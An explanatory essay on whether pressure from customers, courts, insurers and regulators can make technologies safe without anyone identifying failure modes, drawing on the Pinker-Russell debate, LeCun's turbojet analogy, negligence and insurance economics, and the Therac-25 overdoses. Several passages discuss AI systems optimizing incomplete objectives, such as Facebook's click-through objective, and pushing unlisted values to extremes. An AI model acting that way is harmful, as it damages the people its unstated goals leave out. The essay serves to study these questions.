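# Can societal pressure make a technology safe without anyone identifying how it fails?

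## The claim that society will make technology safe, and the reply

Steam boilers, cars and airliners all killed people in their early years at rates that few customers would accept today, and all three became far safer. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how that happened. Some credit societal pressure, meaning the push towards safety from customers, investors, courts, insurers, the press, voters and regulators. They expect the same pressure to make AI safe, and see little need for anyone to work out the particular ways it might go wrong. Their opponents answer that boilers and aircraft became safe because people found particular faults and designed them out, and that someone will have to do the same for AI.

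In June 2020, Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, debated the matter in a conversation the Future of Life Institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). They disagreed less than the title suggests. Russell did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms people across the board, would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably get early warnings, and would then either fix the problem or restrict further development. He said that he and Pinker both expected a good outcome but disagreed about how to ensure it.

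### Pinker's case

Pinker had made the argument that society will make technology safe the year before, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He started from an idea of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. A thermostat keeps a room warm by comparing the temperature with the setting and correcting the difference. Wiener thought that laws, norms, the media and institutions let a society correct itself in a similar way, as long as what its members notice can affect how it is governed.

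Pinker applied this to accidents. Around 1900, he wrote, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death and mutilation at work, at home and in transport. Over the following century, people came to value human life more, and governments and engineers responded to the accident statistics with countless regulations, devices and design changes. He estimated that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century.

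Pinker cites his own book, *Enlightenment Now*, for the twentyfold fall in deaths per worker. He counts from the worst years, which maximizes the fall. Deaths per worker also drop when people leave mines for offices, even if no machine has become safer. Still, corrections for these two effects would have to be enormous to eliminate a fall that large, and Russell accepts that the culture of safety Pinker describes is real.

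Pinker thinks that people who warn of an AI disaster leave all this out. He complains that they write as though engineers will suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

In the conversation, Pinker also argued that engineers already design for more than one goal. He called some well-known thought experiments self-refuting, such as those in which an AI system floods a town because its only goal is to regulate the water behind a dam, or gives people tumours because its only goal is to cure cancer. People who design a car want more from it than speed, so they also fit brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He thought that giving an untested system one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure was so plainly stupid that engineers needed no warning against it. He also argued against Russell using Russell's own remark that nobody talks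 about building bridges that don't fall down, because people "just call it building bridges".

He also argued that worry does harm, because fear has held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and clever people who study remote catastrophes could be working on climate change or pandemics. If a tiny probability of extinction justified any expense, he said, people would have to guard against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether this was a good idea.

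### Russell's reply

Russell's main point was that people cannot deal with a failure mode, a specific way in which a system can go wrong, unless they talk about it. He took his example from nuclear engineering. Some reactor designs use molten sodium to carry heat out of the core; the heat then passes to water, which boils and drives a turbine. Sodium reacts violently with water. So someone has to ask what happens if the two meet, and whether the explosion could rip off the containment, the shell that keeps radioactive material in. Once someone has asked, designers have something to work on. They can, for instance, put a second sodium circuit between the reactor's own sodium and the water, so that a leak on the turbine side does not reach the core. (Russell added that the Chernobyl accident was "not so dissimilar", which is generous. That reactor used water as its coolant and had no sodium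 circuit.)

In his account, the culture of safety consists of such exchanges, in which one person points out what a design will do and the others change the design. He contrasted it with the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which he said kept asserting that nothing bad was happening.

Pinker had also put a good deal of trust in testing. Russell thought this optimistic and cited Intel's Pentium processor. Intel ran billions of test calculations on the chip and still missed a flaw in its arithmetic circuitry. (Russell remembered the flaw as affecting multiplication, but the 1994 Pentium bug affected division.) Russell thought formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have exposed it. Tests catch the failures that testers happen to provoke, so a tester with some idea of what to look for has a large advantage over one with none.

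Russell most wanted to discuss failures caused by incomplete objectives. Designers give a system a list of things to achieve, and the system searches for the actions that score best. Anything missing from the list does not affect the score, so the system may push it to an extreme to do slightly better on something listed. His example was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it among human values because nobody is proposing to change it, yet plenty of people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. Pinker's example of brakes and mufflers did not satisfy him because a list of a thousand goals might still leave out a million.

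Russell supported his theory with an online exchange he had with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was working at Facebook. LeCun told him that only an extremely stupid person would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it on a global scale. Russell asked about click-through, the rate at which users click on what an algorithm shows them. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using it years ago, and when Russell asked why, LeCun said it was the incorrect objective. If Russell's account is accurate, a company full of able engineers once deployed a system with the kind of mistake that Pinker thought too foolish to need a warning.

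Late in the conversation, Pinker made what is probably his best rejoinder. He argued that the messiness that stops testers from foreseeing every failure should also stop any machine from becoming all-powerful, since a machine also has to learn about people and physics by slow experiment. This counts against stories in which a system outwits everybody at once, but it does little to explain away the click-through case, where a very simple algorithm was enough to cause harm.

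### Turbojets and root causes

LeCun bases his own version of the optimistic case on an analogy with the jet engine. According to Fortune (2023), he compared demanding safe human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe before, he said, anyone had invented one. He added that if people realise something isn't safe, "you just don't build it".

LeCun gave a fuller version in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A two-engine airliner can now fly halfway round the world on turbojets that run very hot for many hours. Engineers achieved this by fine-tuning the designs for decades, he said, not by discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. He doubted that the engine makers General Electric and Snecma have separate safety groups, because a better turbojet is a safer one. He said AI developers will likewise build in guardrails (limits on what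 a system may do), find that some are slightly wrong, and correct them. He called it ridiculous to suppose that one small error would kill everybody.

This combines several arguments. The remark about 1930 is a reason to wait before designing safeguards in detail, but it doesn't show that people will find them without searching when the time comes. The remark about safety groups is an empirical claim about how engine makers work, which the history of jet engines can confirm or refute. The talk of fine-tuning is the most interesting part, because engineers do not tune an engine at random. They alter a part because something cracked, overheated or wore out sooner than they expected, which means they have found out what went wrong. LeCun comes close to granting this in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, where he says that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, and that the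 real talent lies in designing one that doesn't. TIME's editors added a note after his answer saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind modern aviation safety.

LeCun's comparison also depends on early failures being small enough to survive. He thinks they will be, because he expects machines to become intelligent gradually, reaching the level of a cat or a parrot long before that of a person, and engineers to learn to build guardrails at each step. Someone who expects a sudden jump in ability, or a failure that stays hidden until the system is in use everywhere, has no reason to accept the comparison.

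Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, tells a similar story about the past but draws a different lesson. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he recalls that the first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, that companies sold drugs without testing them, and that many X-ray technicians lost hands working with unshielded machines. After a disaster, people looked for the root cause and introduced a remedy. Crawford calls this a reliable path to safety whose one drawback was that people had to die first. During the twentieth century, the public increasingly demanded care before release. He approves, although he thinks excessive caution has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments. He wants people who favour technology to look eagerly for the risks of AI so that they can solve them.

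In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that market forces will in many cases give companies enough incentive to prevent AI accidents, and that safety regulation should fill any gaps. They point to self-driving car companies, among which the more careful have done better, and to older industries in which companies competed by skimping on safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

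### Failure mode, hazard analysis, diagnosis, precursor

"Tumble dryers catch fire" describes an outcome, while a failure mode describes how that outcome happens. For example, lint gets past the filter, settles on the heating element and ignites. An engineer who knows this can test for it by running a dryer with a torn filter and inspecting the element, and can design against it by adding a second filter or a switch that cuts the power.

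Hazard analysis is a systematic search, before any accident, for ways a system could cause harm. An engineer goes through a clothes dryer part by part and asks what happens if the filter tears, the fan stops or the thermostat sticks. Diagnosis comes after an accident or near miss, as when an investigator takes apart a burnt dryer and finds charred lint on the heating element. A precursor is a minor event or near miss that shows the same failure mode as a later or possible disaster, such as a smell of scorching or a brown mark on a towel.

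People can put pressure on a manufacturer without knowing how its product fails. The owner who sues, the insurer who pays for the damaged kitchen and the newspaper that prints a photograph of it all push the manufacturer to do something, and none of them has to know about the lint.

A failure mode also does not always lie in one faulty part. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter built on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as an emergent property, arising from technology, people and institutions acting together. A dryer with no defects can still start a fire if a builder has enclosed it in an airless cupboard and the tenants run it overnight. This makes diagnosis both harder and more necessary. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae ranks rigorous analysis of failures among the most critical challenges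 in managing the risks of such systems, because people need it to govern and improve their safety.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The view that society will see to safety comes in versions of very different strength.

- The strong claim: pressure is enough even if nobody identifies failure modes, before or after accidents.
- The trial-and-error claim: engineers should diagnose failure modes as they appear in use, and need not seek them in advance.
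- The ordinary-engineering claim: engineers will anticipate the realistic failure modes unprompted, so outside warnings about remote ones add nothing.

Hardly anyone believes, once the claim is spelled out, that societal pressure can make a technology safe without anyone identifying how it fails. Pinker seems to come closest when he credits norms and the rising value of life, but the mechanism he describes depends on accident statistics. Those statistics make cars safer only if somebody reads the reports, notices that drivers are dying against the steering column, and fits a belt or a column that collapses. His "devices, and design changes" all presuppose a diagnosis of that kind. He also gives an example of pressure without a diagnosis, the rules against using a mobile phone near a petrol pump, which he finds ludicrous. If he is right, pressure produced those rules in response to a failure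 mode that nobody has shown to exist.

Pinker describes trial and error when he writes about the history of accidents, but about AI he mostly makes the ordinary-engineering claim, as with the bridges. LeCun makes the trial-and-error claim about turbojets and guardrails, but he moves towards the ordinary-engineering claim when he says that safety needs no specific provisions beyond better design. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already defended the trial-and-error position at length for technology in general. Crawford accepts that safety came about through trial and error but rejects it as a policy for the future. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the market for the incentive and on testing for the rest, since they expect a system that takes commands too literally to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. They concede that market forces probably fell short with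 social media, partly because people can seldom trace a harm to a fault in the product, as they can after a crash. This is a problem for the strong claim in particular, because customers and courts find it hard to punish a company for a failure that nobody can attribute.

Russell denies all three. He knows that nuclear engineers look for failures unprompted, but doubts that AI researchers did. As evidence, he quoted a letter from a former president of the AAAI, a learned society for AI, who wrote that five years earlier everyone had thought Russell was nuts, and that Russell had been right. One friendly letter is weak evidence, but Pinker partly conceded the point. He said that he favours testing a system before use and trying to anticipate its failure modes, and that perhaps he had overestimated the common sense of the AI community.

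Pinker and Russell disagree about less than they did at first, since both want engineers to anticipate failures. Pinker wants engineers to attend to "reasonable" failures and thinks that scenarios of human extinction fall outside ordinary engineering. Russell answered that nobody could object to concentrating on reasonable risks, and that the systems now attracting enormous investment could have global consequences. Neither offered a way to tell beforehand whether a failure mode is reasonable or fanciful. Any chemist could have predicted how sodium would react with water, but there is no equally settled science for a machine that nobody has built, so people fall back on their general opinion of how competent engineers are.

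Russell and Pinker also touched on fossil fuels, a case in which people saw the harm and did nothing. Russell compared the industry to a machine with a badly chosen objective, and said that people had pointed out the danger a hundred years ago but weren't taken seriously. Pinker explained it more simply, saying that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage that burning fuel does to others. Economists call such damage an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the maker and the buyer, so the price leaves it out. On either account, knowing about the danger was not enough to make anybody remove it. Pressure and knowledge can each be present without the other.

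### Which technologies get onto the list

Optimists often support their case with old fears that came to nothing. LeCun told Fridman that people once expected electricity to kill everyone and believed that train passengers could not breathe at more than 50 kilometres an hour, and he recommended a website that collects such clippings. The usual objection is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by only the members that passed some selection. Trains and electric light are on the list because they stayed in use and people came to regard them as safe enough. Hydrogen airships and the pesticides and food additives that governments withdrew are missing because the warnings about them were sound. Applying the lesson to AI assumes that AI belongs with the trains, which is the point in dispute.

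This objection succeeds fully against the argument from old fears and partly against the turbojet example. LeCun picked a success, so his example shows that decades of refinement can make a very complicated machine reliable, but not how often they do. Estimating that frequency would require a list of all the machines that engineers spent decades trying to make safe, including the failures.

This objection applies much less to Pinker's figure, because a death rate for all transport accidents includes passengers who died in machines the public later gave up. If abandoning airships saved lives, that saving belongs in his total, and he could fairly say that a society that abandons a dangerous machine is correcting itself as he describes. But the objection does show that the total can fall by 95 percent while particular technologies never become safe, so the fall doesn't guarantee that the next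 technology will become safe.

The figure also has weaknesses unrelated to this kind of selection. It covers only accidents, so it leaves out slow harms such as those from burning fossil fuels. Nobody would be left to compile statistics after a disaster with no survivors, so a long decline in common accidents is poor evidence about the rarest and largest ones. Pinker can reply that such disasters are too improbable to plan for, and he may be right, but that is a separate argument about probability, which the accident record doesn't support.

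A technology's survival is also a poor measure of its safety. Nuclear power has lost ground in several countries. Russell argued that the industry lost public support because it paid too little attention to its risks, while Pinker argued that vivid accidents frightened people away from an energy source that kills far fewer people than fossil fuels do. If Pinker is right, a society can abandon a technology that was safer than its replacement. Societies also keep using cars, even though traffic accidents kill a million and a quarter people a year by Pinker's own figure. A fair test of the two claims therefore has to include technologies with poor or disputed safety records as well as the celebrated successes.

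Each claim predicts a different order of events. If the strong claim is true, harm should fall when pressure rises, whether or not anyone has yet worked out how the machine fails. The trial-and-error claim predicts deaths, then diagnosis, then improvement, with early losses that a society can bear. On the ordinary-engineering claim, manufacturers should turn out to have found the important failure modes by themselves, before outsiders raised them. Russell's position would gain most from cases in which somebody named a failure early and the makers either designed it out or ignored the warning and paid for it. Three questions bring out the order in any particular industry:

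- What pressure was there on the makers, and who exerted it?
- When did someone identify the failures that mattered, and had people already died of them?
- When did harm fall, measured against how much people were using the technology?

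## How customers, courts and insurers push manufacturers towards safety

The pressure on a manufacturer is mostly financial. Customers buy elsewhere, courts award damages, and insurers raise premiums, so the manufacturer spends on safety to avoid these losses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the ideal case, in which a company and its buyers both know exactly how dangerous a product is. Buyers will then pay less for a dangerous product or refuse it, and the company will spend about as much on safety as society would want. This can happen without government orders or outsiders who understand how the product works.

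In practice, somebody always lacks some of this knowledge. How much that matters depends on who applies the pressure, because a customer needs far less evidence to stop buying a brand than a lawyer needs to sue its manufacturer.

### Reputation

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a firm honest about quality if no court enforced its promises and its managers cared only about money. Such a firm can make a quick gain by selling shoddy goods at the price of good ones, but once its customers find out, it loses the profits from their later purchases. So it will keep its quality up as long as those later profits are worth more to it today than the quick gain.

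A simplified version needs four quantities. Let s be what the firm saves by cutting a corner once, m the yearly profit it owes to its good name, r the rate at which it discounts future money, and q the chance that its customers catch it. A profit of m every year for ever is worth m/r today, so the firm keeps its quality up if

q × m/r ≥ s

Suppose cutting a corner on safety saves a firm $1 million, its reputation brings in $200,000 a year and the discount rate is 10 percent. The reputation is then worth $2 million, so the firm will not cut the corner if customers have at least an even chance of catching it (q ≥ 0.5). If the harm is hard to trace and q is only 0.01, cutting the corner still saves $1 million, but the expected loss is only $20,000. The firm's reputation would have to bring in $10 million a year, fifty times as much, to remove the incentive.

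Delay has a similar effect. If customers are certain to find out, but only after twenty years, the $2 million at stake is worth about $300,000 today, so the firm cuts the corner. With these figures, the potential loss deters the firm only if the harm comes to light within about seven years.

Klein and Leffler's own model has no q, because they assumed that customers talk to each other at no cost and all hear about any cheating immediately. They add in a note that cheating would be more profitable if customers communicated less well, if they forgot past cheating, or if new customers who didn't know about it kept arriving.

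To catch the firm here, someone only has to connect the harm with its product, and the owner of a burnt dryer can do that without knowing about the lint. This is probably the best argument for the strong claim that pressure is enough even if nobody identifies how things fail. But the inequality describes managers who are knowingly deciding whether to cut a corner. If nobody at the firm knows that lint collects on the heating element, nobody is weighing s against anything. A valuable reputation gives managers a reason to look for hazards, but they still have to find them.

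Klein and Leffler's more surprising result is that customers have to pay more than a better product costs to make, or it never reaches the market. Under perfect competition the price only just covers the cost of production, so an honest firm earns nothing extra and has nothing to lose. It would cheat even if every customer were sure to hear of it. Customers can work this out, so they pay only for the quality they can check before buying. A premium gives the firm something to lose, and Klein and Leffler compare it to protection money. Firms compete for the premium by spending money on things they would lose along with the business, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. No premium will keep a firm honest if everyone knows the date on which it will close, because the threat depends on the firm having a future.

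A later review by the economist MacLeod found that this mechanism works much better for some kinds of goods than for others, and that better law would often do more.

All this assumes that customers know which firm made what. George Akerlof showed in 1970 what can happen when sellers know more than buyers and have no reputation to lose. If buyers cannot tell a safe dryer from a dangerous one, they will offer only what an average dryer is worth. That doesn't cover the cost of the safe one, so its maker leaves the market, the average dryer gets worse and buyers offer still less. Klein and Leffler cite Akerlof for the related point that when buyers cannot tell makers apart, one maker's fires lead them to distrust all dryers, and that maker bears only a fraction of the loss.

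Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces fell short in the case of social media, which has a low q even though everybody knows who runs the platforms. Many people blame recommendation algorithms for various social ills, but researchers still disagree about whether they are right, according to the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A parent who suspects that a particular feed is making a teenager miserable has no physical evidence to examine. Meanwhile, competition from TikTok has pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. Some of the alleged harm may not exist, in which case nobody should be punished for it. But even if all of it were real, users would find it just as hard to punish the right company.

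### Liability

Courts can also make a firm pay for harm to people who were never its customers. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. Harm to those outsiders is an externality, and damages are one way to make it a cost to the manufacturer.

In American law, the victim of an accident usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under his formula, a party owes a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). According to Perry (2024), the predominant view is that negligence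 law uses this formula to encourage efficient conduct. Scholars revere the case, but senior practitioners have typically never heard of it, according to Open Casebook's *Negligence*.

Suppose a heat-sensitive switch adds $3 to the cost of a dryer and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100,000 fire over the machine's life. The switch prevents $10 of damage on average, which is more than it costs, so the manufacturer is obliged to fit it. This calculation requires somebody to have thought of the switch and to have some idea how often dryers catch fire without one.

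Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, explains that Hand applied his formula to one specific precaution that somebody had left out and to the risk it would have removed, although the formula sounds as if it covers the whole risk of an activity. In that case, the owner of the barge was claiming damages but had not kept a man aboard. The victim must therefore show that some untaken precaution would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require it, according to a standard statement that Guttel (2007) quotes in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*.

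Victims who cannot name a precaution the defendant should have taken tend to lose. In Open Casebook's summary of *Dula McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc.*, an intruder forced his way into a hotel room through a sliding door that was chained but not locked, and attacked the guest. She sued the hotel and lost because she did not prove that it could have taken any cost-effective measure to stop him. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) lists failure to name an untaken precaution or other fault among the grounds on which a judge may decide for the defendant outright. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") makes an exception for accidents that ordinarily happen only when somebody has been careless.

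So negligence law does not fit the strong claim, but it fits the trial-and-error claim much better, because the victim's own expert can diagnose the fault after the accident. The manufacturer then has good reason to fix it in every other machine.

However, the first victims of a new technology may get no compensation. Grady describes two early English cases. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a neighbour had warned the defendant several times that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. The defendant said he would chance it. The rick caught fire and burned down the neighbour's cottages, and the defendant lost the case. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), a new kind of hydrant failed in an exceptionally cold winter and flooded a house. Ice had covered the plugs that should have released the pressure, and the company had not realised that it needed to clear them. The jury found for the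 householder, but the judges overturned the verdict because nobody yet had experience of such a system in severe frost.

Courts judge precautions by what was reasonably apparent beforehand, so the law pushes manufacturers much harder to prevent failures that people have already pointed out than failures nobody has thought of. Outside warnings therefore have a practical use that the ordinary-engineering claim leaves out, because a manufacturer will find it harder to call an accident unforeseeable once someone has publicly described the failure mode. The same legal standard also gives a cynical firm some reason not to look too closely for failures in its own products.

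Under strict liability, by contrast, the victim does not have to name a precaution the firm failed to take. American courts impose it on especially dangerous activities, such as those that may release fumigation gases or radioactive particles, and ask only whether the activity caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. Of all the legal rules, this one comes closest to putting pressure on a firm without anyone identifying how its technology fails. The firm pays for the harm whether or not it could have prevented it, so it has a strong reason to find out which harms it can prevent. If it never finds out, it can keep paying damages, do less of the activity or stop it altogether, but it will not have made the activity itself any safer.

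Both rules depend on the defendant having money. Grady cites Steven Shavell's 1986 work on "judgment-proof" defendants, who are too poor to pay what they owe. For example, a firm with $5 million in assets might sell a product that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $500 million of damage, when a $100,000 precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is $500,000, so the firm clearly has a duty to take the precaution. But the firm can lose at most $5 million, so its own expected loss is $5,000, and a manager who looks only at that figure will skip the precaution. Askell and colleagues expect AI companies to give too little weight to catastrophic failures for the same reason.

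The law can also fail in less obvious ways. Perry finds that courts almost never consider the harm a precaution does to third parties. Grady argues that modern American juries often forgive plain carelessness, and that judges increasingly let them.

### Insurance

Insurers charge manufacturers every year for the small chance of a disaster, and managers find a yearly bill harder to ignore than the chance itself. To set the premium, insurers estimate how often the product will cause a claim and how much each claim will cost. If 10,000 machines cause 20 claims a year at an average of $50,000, the claims come to $1 million. The insurer must then collect $100 per machine, plus an amount for its expenses, its profit and the possibility of a bad year. If machines with a cut-out switch cause half as many claims as machines without one, the insurer can charge less for them, and the manufacturer can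 see how much the switch saves on insurance.

Nobody in this example needs to know why the machines fail. An insurer with enough claims can price the risk by counting them, as malpractice insurers could with anaesthesia, and reward the manufacturers that turn out to be safer. To that extent, insurance supports the strong claim, although somebody still had to think of the switch.

Insurers cannot set premiums just by counting past claims when accidents are rare and very large. Suppose 1,000 machines have run for a year without a claim. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record is compatible with any accident rate up to about 3 in 1,000 machines a year. If an accident would cost $50,000, the insurer might be undercharging by up to $150 per machine, which it can survive. If an accident would cost $500 million, the correct premium might be anywhere from almost nothing to $1.5 million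 per machine. The insurer then has to estimate the accident rate from the design, which requires working out how the machine could fail. Boiler insurers employed inspectors to do this.

Insurers also rely on accidents being largely independent, so that the many customers who have no accident in a given year pay for the few who do. House fires are mostly independent, but 10,000 machines running the same faulty software may all fail in the same week. Askell and colleagues add that an AI accident could be too large for any insurer to cover in full.

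Insurance can also weaken pressure from other people. The man with the hayrick said his own property was insured, which gave him another reason to ignore his neighbour's warnings.

### When rivals cut corners

Askell and her co-authors, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, worried that competition would push AI companies away from safety. They supposed that several companies are developing similar systems and that finishing first is worth more than finishing second. Because testing takes time, a company that cuts its testing improves its own chances and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs too. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their systems are more dangerous.

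To illustrate the trap with invented figures, suppose two companies are racing for a $100 million prize. Careful testing costs $10 million, and a company that skips it can expect to lose $20 million through accidents. If both test, each has an even chance of winning and can expect to make $40 million. If only one skips the tests, its chance of winning rises to 80 percent, so it can expect to make $60 million and its rival $10 million. If both skip them, their chances are even again and each can expect to make $30 million. Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and each can expect $30 million instead of $40 million.

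Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. Some of these problems benefit the public, such as price wars between companies. This one doesn't, because the extra accidents also hurt people outside the race. Both companies in the example skip testing even though they know what it would achieve.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not always sacrifice safety to do so. They answer that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products, so competition cannot drive safety below a level that most people find acceptable. This matches what Narayanan and Kapoor say, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, about regulation in older industries such as garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats,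 mining and early aviation. These comparisons suggest that the problem AI companies face is not wholly new. But this approach relies on regulators to set the minimum level of safety, and Askell and colleagues point out that regulators who cannot judge how risky a system is may set it too high or too low.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also assumes companies gain by being first to market, which may be false. Companies that enter late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies suggest that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. If so, companies have less reason to hurry. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also think companies can avoid rushing at the expense of safety if the companies trust each other, share the gains from cooperating, and have little to lose if a rival cheats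 and little to gain by cheating themselves.

Fierce competition also makes reputation a weaker incentive. Once rivals have driven the price down to cost, the profit margin, m in Klein and Leffler's model, is close to zero, so a good name is hardly worth protecting.

### The Therac-25

Between 1985 and 1987, customers, regulators and lawyers all pressed Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, over its Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. AECL had installed eleven of the machines in Canada and the United States, and six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official inquiry took place. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits and regulators' files.

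The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deep ones with X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread out a weak electron beam. For X-rays, a beam about a hundred times stronger struck a target, and a filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The main danger was that the machine would fire the full-strength beam with the X-ray equipment out of the way. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but in the Therac-25 AECL relied mostly on software.

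The Therac-25 is an imperfect argument for hazard analysis, because AECL had done one in 1983. Its engineers drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could combine to cause it, but they left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them. They put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without giving a reason.

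In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician she had been burned. The technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment is about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could have fired without spreading the beam, and its engineers said no. She sued that autumn, but AECL did not investigate.

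Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine kept stopping and indicating that it had delivered no dose. The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, as operators usually did, and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. This time AECL sent an engineer. The company could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected one of the three switches that sensed the turntable's position. Its engineers simulated a switch failure and found weaknesses in the design. They changed it so that the computer could still locate the turntable if any one switch failed, and AECL told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

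In its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL also admitted that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error is more likely. *The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that AECL may have combined the small chance of a switch failing with the chances of other safeguards failing, and left software out of the calculation.

Four more overdoses followed. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not suspect the machine. Their physicist later explained that they had believed AECL's figure. When they eventually wrote to AECL, it replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it already knew about the Hamilton case.

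Hospitals had little chance of correcting it, because AECL had not told them about the injuries and American hospitals had no duty to report such accidents. Leveson and Turner cite a congressional study that found the FDA learned of fewer than 1 percent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals, so the q of 0.01 in the reputation example was close to realistic for hospital equipment.

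In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered too small a dose, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient was already getting up to look for help when the second dose hit him. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found no such fault, and the centre put the machine back into use. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, saw the same message, and heard another patient moaning, who died within three weeks.

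The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through the sequence with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54, which appeared only when the operator edited the screen quickly enough. Hager had to practise typing faster before he could trigger it at will. An AECL engineer rang the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error, but he managed to after Hager told him to type faster.

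Leveson and Turner explain that speed mattered because the program took about eight seconds to set the bending magnets and could miss a change to the treatment mode made during that time. One part of the program then moved the turntable to the position for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The program did not check whether the turntable position matched the beam settings.

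By January 1986 AECL, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, had faced a lawsuit, a demand from the Canadian regulator and a letter from the Hamilton clinic's lawyer. In response, it redesigned a part and issued new instructions. But the switch it repaired was probably not to blame, and its claim of success made doctors less likely to suspect the machine. The operator and physicist at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, later found a fault because they could repeat what had happened.

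The Therac-25 case is weaker evidence than it may seem that safety depends on finding each fault. Leveson and Turner warn against chasing individual bugs, since almost any complex program will misbehave under some conditions. The Therac-20 had the same bug. A physicist in Chicago noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, and he traced this to their unusual ways of editing the screen. Each time, the protective circuits had kept the beam off. Their designers did not need to know about the bug because they had guarded against its possible result, a beam that was not spread out. That is also a failure mode, and engineers could identify it and design against it before anyone had written the software. Looking back thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that even where engineers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them.

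Several people had asked for such a safeguard before the deaths in Tyler. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer, and the Canadian regulator asked for the same in November. The regulator also wanted certain dose errors to shut the machine down completely, which might have spared the first Tyler patient his second dose. AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press the key from five to three. In January 1987 a different software fault caused another overdose at Yakima. The following month the FDA and its Canadian counterpart told hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and Leveson and Turner record that AECL announced a circuit to cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the cause. AECL also agreed to fit the turntable device, seventeen months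 after the consultant recommended it.

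## Steam boilers

American steamboats exploded often enough, over enough years, for historians to compare the number of explosions with the distance people travelled. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly explosion to June 1816, when scalding water hit the crew of the Washington near Marietta, Ohio. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 explosions had killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 by 1848. Nancy Leveson repeats his figures in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

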